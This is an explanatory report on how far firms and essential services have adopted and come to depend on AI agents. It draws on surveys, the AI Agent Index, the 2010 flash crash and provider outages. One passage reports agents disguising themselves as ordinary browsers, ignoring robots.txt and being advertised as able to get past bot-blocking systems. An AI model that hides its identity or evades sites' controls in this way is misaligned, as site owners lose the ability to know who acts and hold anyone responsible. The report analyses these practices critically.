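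Use remains concentrated in a few MCP servers. In early December 2026, *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, from the small tracking site AgentMarketIndex, listed 78,140 servers but had install counts for only 24,806. Ten of those 24,806 accounted for about 65% of the 99 million installs over 30 days. Most published servers may therefore add very little to what deployed agents can reach.

### How much agents do alone

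*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It records 45 facts about each, drawn from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, but includes no tests of how the agents behaved.

They rated autonomy on a five-level scale according to the user's role:

1. The user is an operator, who directs the work and makes the decisions.
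2. The user is a collaborator, who plans and carries out the work together with the agent.
3. The user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice.
4. The user is an approver, who signs off on particular steps.
5. The user is an observer, who watches an agent that runs by itself.

The 12 chat products mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. The five browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. Perplexity's Comet, for instance, gives users little chance to intervene between the request and the result. Firms set up the 13 enterprise agents to handle business processes. People work closely with these agents at levels 1 and 2 while designing a process, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a changed database record can trigger it without a user's request, which removes a buffer and so tightens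 coupling.

Autonomy in this sense is related to authority but distinct from it. A "deep research" mode that reads websites for half an hour can rate as high as level 5 even if it changes nothing. Approval rules are a more direct measure of authority. Staufer and colleagues found that three developer tools among the 30 agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

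Almost all the products use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, yet they cover the whole range of autonomy. ChatGPT's ordinary chat is at level 1, while ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to level 4 and asks for approval at checkout. Product design evidently has a large effect on how much authority an agent has, whatever the model's capability.

The AI Agent Index website states that autonomy levels are rising as developers release more agents. The evidence for a rise is thin because the index covers a single date and the previous year's edition used different criteria. The index also included only agents that had write access to a computer and could make at least three tool calls on their own, which excluded more restricted products. It can therefore show that widely available agents have substantial authority, but not what share of all AI systems do.

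Firms may also allow agents to do less than the products permit. Stein cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Since an update to MCP in July 2026, companies can also decide centrally which servers their staff may access, as McCaffrey (2026) explains in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*. A firm could use this to connect its agents to more systems with confidence, or to cut them off from systems that employees had connected on their own.

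Like the download study, the index doesn't measure how much firms depend on their agents. It does document that the products' developers rely on three families of models, but a firm might use an agent built on one of them, such as Claude, only to book meeting rooms.

### Agents on other people's websites

Companies that own a service can decide which tools to offer agents, and many now do. Official servers that Stein identified as coming from registered companies accounted for 45 million of 78 million downloads. But these include Microsoft's Playwright, which controls a web browser and so gives agents access to sites that Microsoft doesn't own. The owners of those sites may never have agreed to serve agents.

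Websites may not know that an agent is visiting. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products publish stable identifying details that a website can check: the text the agent sends to describe itself and the range of internet addresses it uses. Six products identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm their origin with a published key.

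Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Developers of six products say their crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, follow it. Agents that carry out tasks for a user often don't. Browser Use, another company in the index, advertises that its agent can get past systems designed to block bots. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for someone is like a human assistant doing the same, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply.

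That argument is reasonable for reading a public page, but much weaker when an agent places orders or changes an account, because the site's owner may then need to know who or what is responsible. Amazon threatened legal action over the failure of Perplexity's Comet to identify itself as an agent, and filed a complaint against Perplexity in 2025. If Amazon wins, other sites could also demand that agents identify themselves, and browser agents might lose access to some sites even if the models behind them don't change.

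## How deeply have firms built AI into their work, and what slows them?

A count of published tools doesn't show how many firms use them, so researchers ask the firms. The answers depend heavily on the question, because a company can buy AI tools that hardly anyone uses. Its staff can also use a chatbot every day without connecting it to any other system, and it can run an agent for a year without changing how anyone else works.

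### One American firm in five

The best evidence on how many firms use AI at all comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, because the sample is nationally representative and the Bureau doesn't sell AI. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that only used a chatbot to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The survey then began asking about "any business function" (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

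This change makes the series easy to misread. According to the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025 under the old question, then jumped to 17.3% in November under the new one. The old series had been growing by about a quarter of a percentage point a month, which would have added only half a point over those two months, so nearly all of the jump came from the wording.

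Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of US firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for the period ending 3 May, with 39.7% in the information sector and around 14% in retail. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Among firms with 250 or more employees, 37% used AI.

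*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. Firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for how widely a firm had built AI into its functions and operations, the paper found no significant link between individual workers' use of AI and job cuts. A firm can apparently have many staff using AI and still depend on them as much as before.

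### From access to reorganised work

Most figures on deeper use of AI come from consultancies and software suppliers that charge firms for help with it. These sellers benefit if firms appear eager to use AI but unready for it. The executives who answer their surveys also may not know what happens in every department.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which drew answers from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The consultancy Deloitte published two surveys in 2026, one on AI in general (*State of AI in the Enterprise*, summarised in Help Net Security's *More employees get AI tools, fewer rely on them at work*) and one on agents. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026), an Indian IT services company, surveyed leaders of organisations with revenues of at least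 $500 million.

| What firms have done | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Given workers approved AI tools | about 60% of workers | Deloitte: over 3,200 business and IT leaders, late 2025 |
| Moved a significant share of AI experiments into production | 25% | Deloitte: the same leaders |
| Scaled up agents in at least one function | 40% of large organisations, 22% of smaller ones | Tinkoff and colleagues: 1,719 people, May–June 2026 |
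| Deployed coordinated agents at scale | 15% | Deloitte: 501 US leaders, April–June 2026 |
| Obtained agents that can securely coordinate work across applications | 9% | TCS: 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries |
| Fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI | about 28% | Tinkoff and colleagues: calculated from their results for two groups |

The surveys used different samples and definitions, so the rows don't describe one group of firms at successive stages.

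Daily use is the hardest of these levels to measure. In these mostly large organisations, the share of workers with approved tools rose from under 40% to about 60% in a year, but Help Net Security reports that a smaller share uses them in everyday work. Workers gained access to the tools faster than they changed their habits.

*Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that 79% of 2,005 executives said their companies had agents in production. Genpact, which commissioned the survey, sells agent-related services. The 79% would include a company with only one agent, checking invoices in one office. McKinsey asked about each business function separately, and no more than 12% of respondents reported having scaled up agents in any one function. The share was highest in IT and lowest in manufacturing, at 3%.

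Deloitte's 15% needs similar caution because the survey covered only organisations that were already at least piloting agents. If only half of comparable organisations were doing so, the share among all of them would be 7% or 8%.

Redesigning work is a bigger step than running an agent. In a McKinsey survey, 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Many firms instead add agents to existing processes, which Deloitte calls layering. An AI architect at one healthcare company told Deloitte that redesign was too expensive because managers wanted a return within three to six months and only layering could provide one.

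So far, deeper use hasn't spread the financial benefits to more firms. The share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of all respondents who attributed any earnings to AI stayed at 37%. (The measure is EBIT, or earnings before interest and taxes.)

### Acting without approval

Only 10% of the leaders in the TCS survey said their organisations let agents carry out decisions across several functions without human approval. A survey by Avanade, a technology consultancy, seems to contradict this. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that more than half of Avanade's 3,600 respondents said their teams' AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval. All of them worked at companies with revenues above $500 million, so company size doesn't explain the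 difference.

The survey results probably differ because the questions did. In Avanade's survey, 54% of respondents had generative AI tools that could at least act within set rules. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19% of respondents across all markets said generative AI completed defined processes from beginning to end without routine approval. The tools of the other 35% or so could only act within set rules, which might mean sending a standard reply to a customer. A firm could easily allow this in one department and still forbid agents to make decisions across several. Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research* describes a survey of 545 executives in which nearly 80% of organisations ran agents under supervision, with people keeping the final say over most actions.

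Avanade also asked about robotic process automation, software that repeats a scripted series of clicks and entries. Although this software is far less capable than a language model, 56% of respondents said it could act without routine review, about the same share as for generative AI. Firms evidently give authority to software that does a narrow job predictably, even if it can do nothing else. This fits the idea that authority depends partly on reliability at a particular task, and fits less well with the idea that it follows general capability.

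### Connecting one agent

Suppose a manufacturer wants an AI agent to settle disputes with suppliers over late payments. The model can read a contract and write a polite letter. Most of the remaining work is connecting it to other systems, first so that it can find the facts of each dispute.

When a payment is late, the order may be in the purchasing system, the delivery record in the warehouse system, and the contract attached to an old email. The reason for the delay may be known only to a buyer who agreed by phone to send half the goods back. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* (2026) reports that large organisations use an average of 957 applications, only 27% of which connect with one another. An earlier Salesforce report gave 1,061 applications and a share below 30%, so the share has barely changed.

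Salesforce surveyed 1,050 IT leaders in organisations with at least 1,000 employees in October and November 2025. Salesforce owns MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications, and Deloitte Digital, which contributed to the research, is a MuleSoft partner, as Computer Weekly's *Governance lags agentic AI adoption in the UK, says Salesforce* notes. Both companies benefit if a low share of connected applications alarms people. A share below 100% is not necessarily a problem, because some applications don't need to be connected. The figure also measures only links between applications, and an agent could have separate access to two programs that don't connect with each other.

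Even with access to every system, the agent may not be able to combine the records, because one system might list a supplier under its legal name and another under its brand. Sarah Constantin's essay *The Great Data Integration Schlep* (2024) describes the tedious work of getting a company's data into one place and a usable format before anyone can analyse it. Some facts aren't in any system. In the TCS survey, 44% of respondents said important business knowledge remained in employees' heads or in scattered documents.

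Old software makes AI harder to integrate. A firm's warehouse program may have no API, only a screen where a clerk looks up one delivery at a time. The firm can replace the program, let the agent operate the screen, or have an engineer write a nightly export. The export is cheap, but it gives the agent yesterday's records, so the agent may report goods as missing when they arrived this morning. In Salesforce's survey, 37% of IT leaders named old or incompatible systems as a main obstacle.

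Firms also have to decide what an agent may see. An agent settling a dispute with one supplier needs only one contract, but the available login may give it access to all of them. Ali Sarrafi, chief executive of the software company Kovant, told Help Net Security that an agent with permission to look up travellers' preferences should see only those of the person whose trip it is booking. Most permission systems grant access to a person or a program, whereas Sarrafi wants it to depend on the task. Firms that buy agents from several vendors also have to set their rules several times. Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* found no common protocol for managing agents on other companies' platforms.

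The security team has to approve all this, and it has reason to be slow. Risk, compliance and legal concerns were the most common obstacle in Salesforce's survey, at 42%. Among the companies in Avanade's survey that had introduced AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% had lost track of what their AI was doing or what its permissions were. Of the 87% of managers who wanted quicker authorisation, 91% also said they needed a more effective way to approve and monitor AI.

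Finally, the people who control the information may not want to share it. In a survey by HFS Research (2026), which the IT services company Infosys distributes, 52% reported resistance to putting agents into workflows, and 80% agreed that agents need detailed data on performance and activity. An employee could reasonably suspect that a manager will read that data too. In the example, the buyer who made an informal deal by phone has little to gain from an agent that asks why the payment was late.

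Staff can also connect company data to AI systems without the firm's approval and without an engineer building a link. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told the Avanade researchers about uploading business information to an AI app despite fully understanding the security risk. Surveys of approved systems will miss these connections.

### An assistant who works for free

Human assistants can face these obstacles too. Branwen's *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard* suggests that anyone who thinks AI is too stupid to help with a job should ask whether a person working for free could do it using only emails. If not, the problem isn't the difference between human and artificial intelligence. A free temp who had no logins and didn't know about the phone call couldn't settle the supplier dispute either.

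Branwen's example is a short essay he wrote about why cats bite people who pet them. He thought that even the then-current models Claude 3.5 and o1-preview could probably have written it if they had been able to search his notes, imitate his style and insert the text in the right place on his website. In a chat window they could do none of this, and their advice added less than 5% of the essay's value. He said he would pay $100 each time a system turned one sentence of his into a finished draft for him to approve. He had about ten such ideas a month, so he would have paid about $1,000 a month, but he was spending about $50.

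Agents can now search and edit a user's files, so some of what he lacked has become common. That change came from both better models and better access, so the example can't separate their effects. It does show that low spending on AI is poor evidence of low capability.

A company has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Branwen argues that firms have few gaps that an AI could fill immediately, because they developed without AI and arranged their work to avoid needing it, and a firm full of such gaps would have gone bankrupt long ago. He adds that it doesn't matter whether a data scientist or an AI reads the data if an employee's career depends on nobody reading it. He expects some technologies to spread mainly as new organisations replace old ones, which can take decades.

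The surveys support this only in part. Large firms use AI more than small ones and are scaling up agents faster, although they usually have more old software and more departments to persuade. But they can also afford more of the work needed to connect AI to their systems. Branwen's argument is about a firm's age more than its size, so a better test would compare young and old firms of the same size in the same industry.

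### Factories and the electric motor

Factories were also slow to adopt electric motors. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why computers had done so little for productivity and compared them with electric motors. American power companies began selling electricity from central stations in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half.

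A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first used electricity by replacing the engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts, much as firms now layer agents onto existing processes. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. This often meant rebuilding the factory, so owners whose old buildings still worked had good reason to wait, and new and growing industries led the change. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

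Rebuilding the factory around separate motors also made its machines less dependent on each other, because workers could repair one while the others kept running. But a factory that bought its power now depended on an electricity company. Firms that reorganise around agents could likewise loosen some internal links while depending more on a few AI suppliers. Only 7% of the leaders in the TCS survey said they had organisation-wide plans for switching AI providers without interruption.

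Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a more general account in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a major new technology has to spend time and money on training, new processes and other changes that official statistics mostly don't count as investment. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of a product a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its processes. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers have created something useful. When all 100 return to production with the better processes, they make 115 units. Measured productivity jumps, but the figures leave out the earlier work that made the gain possible. A graph of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

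The authors estimate that counting such investments related to computer hardware and software would put American productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

This dip would explain why the share of firms reporting earnings from AI hasn't grown, since many could still be paying for the change. But the share would also stay flat if agents weren't much use. The most successful firms in McKinsey's survey had redesigned their work far more often than the others, as the J-curve would suggest, but this group had only 92 respondents, and profitable firms may have more money for redesign. A survey could tell these explanations apart only if it followed firms from before they redesigned their work until several years afterwards.

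### Can AI shorten the delay?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the older pattern. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, because each has its own limits on speed. A laboratory can release a much better model in a few months, but a hospital still has to test how the model performs with its patients, and staff have to learn when to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it, citing a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

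Others doubt that the comparison holds, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. Branwen expects reorganising workflows to be one of the first jobs people would give a sufficiently capable model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would find it much easier to adopt an AI that could join like a remote worker, with its own accounts and messages, than to build systems around weaker models. He thought such AIs might arrive before firms had finished connecting the weaker models, in which case AI's economic value could jump. A slow rise in today's surveys would then be a poor guide to the next few years.

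AI already does some of this work. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy at least one piece of software because coding agents could help build it in-house. These agents can also write the link to the warehouse program or match the suppliers' names. More capable models may require less of this work.

They can't give themselves permission, though. Suppose connecting an agent takes 12 months: five for data and software, and seven for security review, negotiation and training (invented figures). If AI cuts the data and software work by 80%, the project takes eight months, a third less than before. Eliminating that work entirely would save only one more month. This is Amdahl's law again, with the organisation as the slow part. Tara Balakrishnan, who helped write McKinsey's report, similarly thinks the limit is increasingly how much change an organisation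 can absorb.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the better explanation of the figures so far, at least for established firms. Their case is weaker for a new company that can start with agents, because it has no old warehouse program and no staff whose routines it must change. It would still need customers and, in some industries, a licence.

Firms have predicted their adoption of AI quite well, but have been less accurate about how it will change their organisation. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of American firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with this. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the following year, but only 14% reported a reduction in 2026. It is therefore uncertain whether firms will meet the expectations in Deloitte's survey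 of 501 leaders, where 31% expected to rebuild at least half of their processes around agents within two years, and 74% within four. If AI can do most of the work of connecting it to firms' systems, the time from pilot to production should fall with each generation of models, even in firms that keep the same staff and approval rules.

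## How dependent have essential services become on AI systems?

A survey of firms can count a marketing agency and an electricity network as one user each, although far more people would suffer if the network failed. Banks, grids, hospitals and armed forces also used automation long before language models existed. Most of it is specialised, such as a trading algorithm or a demand forecast that does only one job. General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude can attempt almost any text task, but they arrived recently and mostly do different work. A figure for "AI in banking" that combines the two kinds of system can make banks look much more dependent on language models than they are.

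### Finance

Card fraud filters are specialised systems that block payments without an employee's approval. They compare the amount, place and seller with the customer's past spending to estimate the chance of fraud. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists better fraud detection among the benefits of AI for consumers. Trading algorithms also buy and sell without a person approving each trade.

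Banks are more cautious with general-purpose models. The most detailed official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommend an action, and a person decides and carries it out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

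Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that these findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, so the 2% with highly autonomous agents is about two firms. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also gave a figure of 2%, but that was the share of AI uses, rather than firms, that were fully autonomous. The matching figures are therefore not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same.

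JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still don't let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times article. This restriction presumably doesn't cover conventional trading algorithms.

In Hong Kong too, financial institutions have connected AI tools to their systems faster than they have given them authority to act. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用* describes a survey of 20 large institutions by the city's securities regulator in July and August 2026. Only 30% used agents in their operations, but 90% had connected AI tools to internal systems. The regulator wants controls in proportion to what an AI system is allowed to do and how much harm it could cause. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so firms can grant AI systems more authority later.

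Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that firms now report wider use of generative AI and agents than of older machine-learning techniques, perhaps because ready-made models need less engineering. But four of the five most common uses are in the back office, so if a typical bank's language models failed, it would probably fall behind on software and paperwork long before it stopped taking payments. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, similarly thought that institutions had so far made limited use of generative AI in critical functions (*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, 2025).

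### Electricity, health care and defence

A grid operator has to match supply to demand from moment to moment, and solar power makes this harder because passing clouds can cut its output within minutes. The National Energy System Operator, which balances Great Britain's grid, uses machine-learning forecasts of solar output that Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, produces from satellite images and weather data. The forecasts are advisory, and engineers in the control room decide how much other generation to keep ready. They could still run the grid without the forecasts, though they would probably keep more gas plants on standby.

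Official figures for electricity mostly describe what AI could do. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that AI-based fault detection could shorten power cuts by 30% to 50%. This doesn't measure dependence, because a grid company could get the full benefit and still be able to find faults without AI.

Health care also relies mainly on systems that advise. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor examines video of the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything in the video that resembles a growth, and the doctor decides whether it is one. By autumn 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, though hospitals do not necessarily use every device they are allowed to buy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,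 2026) describes useful applications of general-purpose models in health care but highly uneven rates of use around the world. One common application turns a recording of a consultation into draft notes, which the doctor then checks.

The American armed forces use some systems that advise people and others that can act on their own. Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other intelligence, and its image-recognition models flag possible targets for people to assess. In 2025, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. On navy ships, the crew can switch Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, to an automatic mode in which it finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot.

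Phalanx entered service in 1980, so a system clearly doesn't need high general capability to be tightly integrated. The navy lets the gun fire without approval because a missile may arrive before anyone could give it, and because the job is narrow enough to test thoroughly. Fraud filters have authority to act for similar reasons. In all four sectors, the systems that act fastest and with least supervision tend to be specialised, while the most generally capable models mostly draft, summarise and recommend.

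### Why some accidents are hard to prevent

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), an influential account of what can go wrong when people build systems like these into one another. He classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways operators didn't plan and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely stops another from teaching. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its engineers know what to monitor.

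Accidents are hard to prevent in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, so the operators misread what is happening, and the damage spreads before they work it out. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. He thought extra safety devices could even cause accidents, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management, since operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but need to follow a set procedure immediately when it is tightly coupled.

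Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both properties but few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup staff and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge. Perrow's categories are also difficult to measure, and people may be inclined to call a system complex only after it has failed. His theory is more useful for identifying where serious accidents could happen than for predicting how often they will.

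### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their account begins with one large order on a day when the market was already falling. At 2.32 p.m., an investment company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

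The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule is often sensible because heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The algorithm would sell about 900 in the next. But if fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth, the volume might reach 30,000, and the algorithm would sell 2,700 even though no new buyers had appeared.

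High-frequency traders, whose algorithms hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the first contracts the company sold and soon began to resell them. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The company's algorithm responded to the rising volume by selling faster, and finished in about 20 minutes. When the company had earlier made a similarly large sale, using manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

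At 2.45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. But by then the fall had spread to shares, because other traders had been buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Many firms' systems paused when prices moved too sharply. These pauses protected the individual firms but together left the market with very few buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

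The large order may not have been the only trigger. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market on that day and others by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. People still disagree about how much he contributed, but a second trigger would fit Perrow's theory well, since Perrow expected several causes to combine.

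The algorithms mostly followed their owners' instructions. None needed general intelligence to cause the crash, and the selling algorithm was arguably dangerous because it was so simple.

### Could language-model agents cause something similar?

A capable agent might have avoided the company's mistake by noticing the collapsing price and either stopping the sales or asking someone whether to continue. It would also have been much slower than a high-frequency trader, because a language model usually takes seconds to choose its next step.

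But even if every agent behaves sensibly, they may still interact badly. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. If they all sell on the same news, they could amplify a fall in prices. Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to misread the news in the same way. 凤凰网 also describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs gradually arrived at manipulated prices by responding to one another, without communicating.

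Regulators would find it hard to anticipate this. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked firms about outside AI suppliers, but few collected data on whether AI was making firms trade in similar ways.

Customers' AI agents could also tighten coupling. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warns in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* that even legitimate agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up bank runs and overwhelm the usual safeguards. Bank runs are already fast. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of them online, tried to withdraw $42 billion on a single day in March 2023. An agent that monitors the news overnight could move its owner's savings before the bank's managers are awake to respond.

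For now, the comparison with 2010 is limited because so few agents can trade or move money unsupervised. A trader who spends ten minutes considering an agent's recommendation adds slack to the system. If firms remove that trader, Perrow's argument will apply much more strongly, even if the agent is no more capable. According to Legal 500, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank's committee, considers the underlying problem an old one, since people have always delegated to agents whose aims differ from their own. He argued for better governance and transparency rather than new regulations. Regulators can also restore slack. After 2010, for example, American exchanges introduced price limits that can pause trading in individual shares.

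### When a provider fails

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors for much of the day after a routine update disconnected many of the company's servers. The outage inconvenienced many people, but most could wait or use another chatbot.

The failure at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, on 20 October 2025 did more damage. For about 15 hours it disrupted apps and websites, including those of several British banks and the UK tax authority. Amazon's summary traces the problem to the software that maintains the internet address of one of its databases. Several copies of this software ran in parallel so that the others could carry on if one failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a new one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that set while it was in use. Programs could no longer find the database, and engineers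 had to repair the record by hand. The failure fits the pattern Perrow described, because the copies involved were there to make the service more reliable.

A few weeks later, on 18 November, a specialised AI system contributed to an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each visitor is a bot. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that the model needs, and the software that handles traffic crashed because the file was too big. Many sites, including ChatGPT, were hard or impossible to reach for about three hours. The bot detector was much more tightly coupled to the rest of the internet than the model behind ChatGPT, even though it is far less capable.

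These incidents suggest that, so far, essential services depend more on cloud providers than on language models. The two overlap because models run in the same companies' data centres. In the British survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, up from 73% in 2024. The top three model suppliers' share rose from 44% to 54%. The sample changed between the surveys, so the trend is less certain than the current concentration. The Financial Stability Board adds that some companies now supply both the models and the computing, so a bank that changes its model might still rely on the same company.

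### Switching models, or going back to people

Replacing one language model with another can be fairly easy, because most providers' APIs work in similar ways and MCP tools aren't tied to one company's models. A firm can therefore connect AI to more of its systems without becoming more dependent on a particular model. Testing the new model is the slow part, since it may respond differently to the same instructions. A bank, for example, has to check that it handles complaints as well as the old one.

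Many firms haven't prepared for this. Lewis Silkin reports that British financial firms rated many of their cloud services as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts for the most important of these systems. *Bank of England*, a German news summary on HeadTopics, reports that the Bank's panel of AI experts warned that providers probably won't become replaceable as quickly as AI use spreads.

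In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, but allowed the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. The six-month allowance suggests that officials didn't expect the department to switch immediately, though a political deadline is only a rough guide to how long a replacement takes.

Returning to manual work may be harder still, because people lose skills they don't use. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced detection software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may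 explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital that lost its software would find adenomas less often than it did before it adopted the software, even though the software only gave advice.

### Does competition make reliance permanent?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, David Duvenaud and others, looks at dependence much more broadly, arguing that people influence economies and governments partly because these need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government funded by oil revenue can more easily ignore its citizens, and the same might be true of one funded by the output of AI.

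People could lose the ability to steer society even if no AI system seeks power and each step looks reasonable to the person who takes it. A firm that keeps people in charge when AI is cheaper will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. These changes also reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for rules that favour it.

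An example with invented figures shows how reliance could grow in this way. Suppose a bank can keep a manual payments desk for £2 million a year. Its AI system has a 5% chance of failing each year, and without the desk a failure would cost the bank £20 million. The expected loss is £1 million a year, so the bank saves money by closing the desk. But if the failure would also cost customers and other firms £100 million, the total expected loss is £6 million a year, and closing the desk is a mistake for society as a whole. A bank that kept its desk out of public spirit would have higher costs than its competitors.

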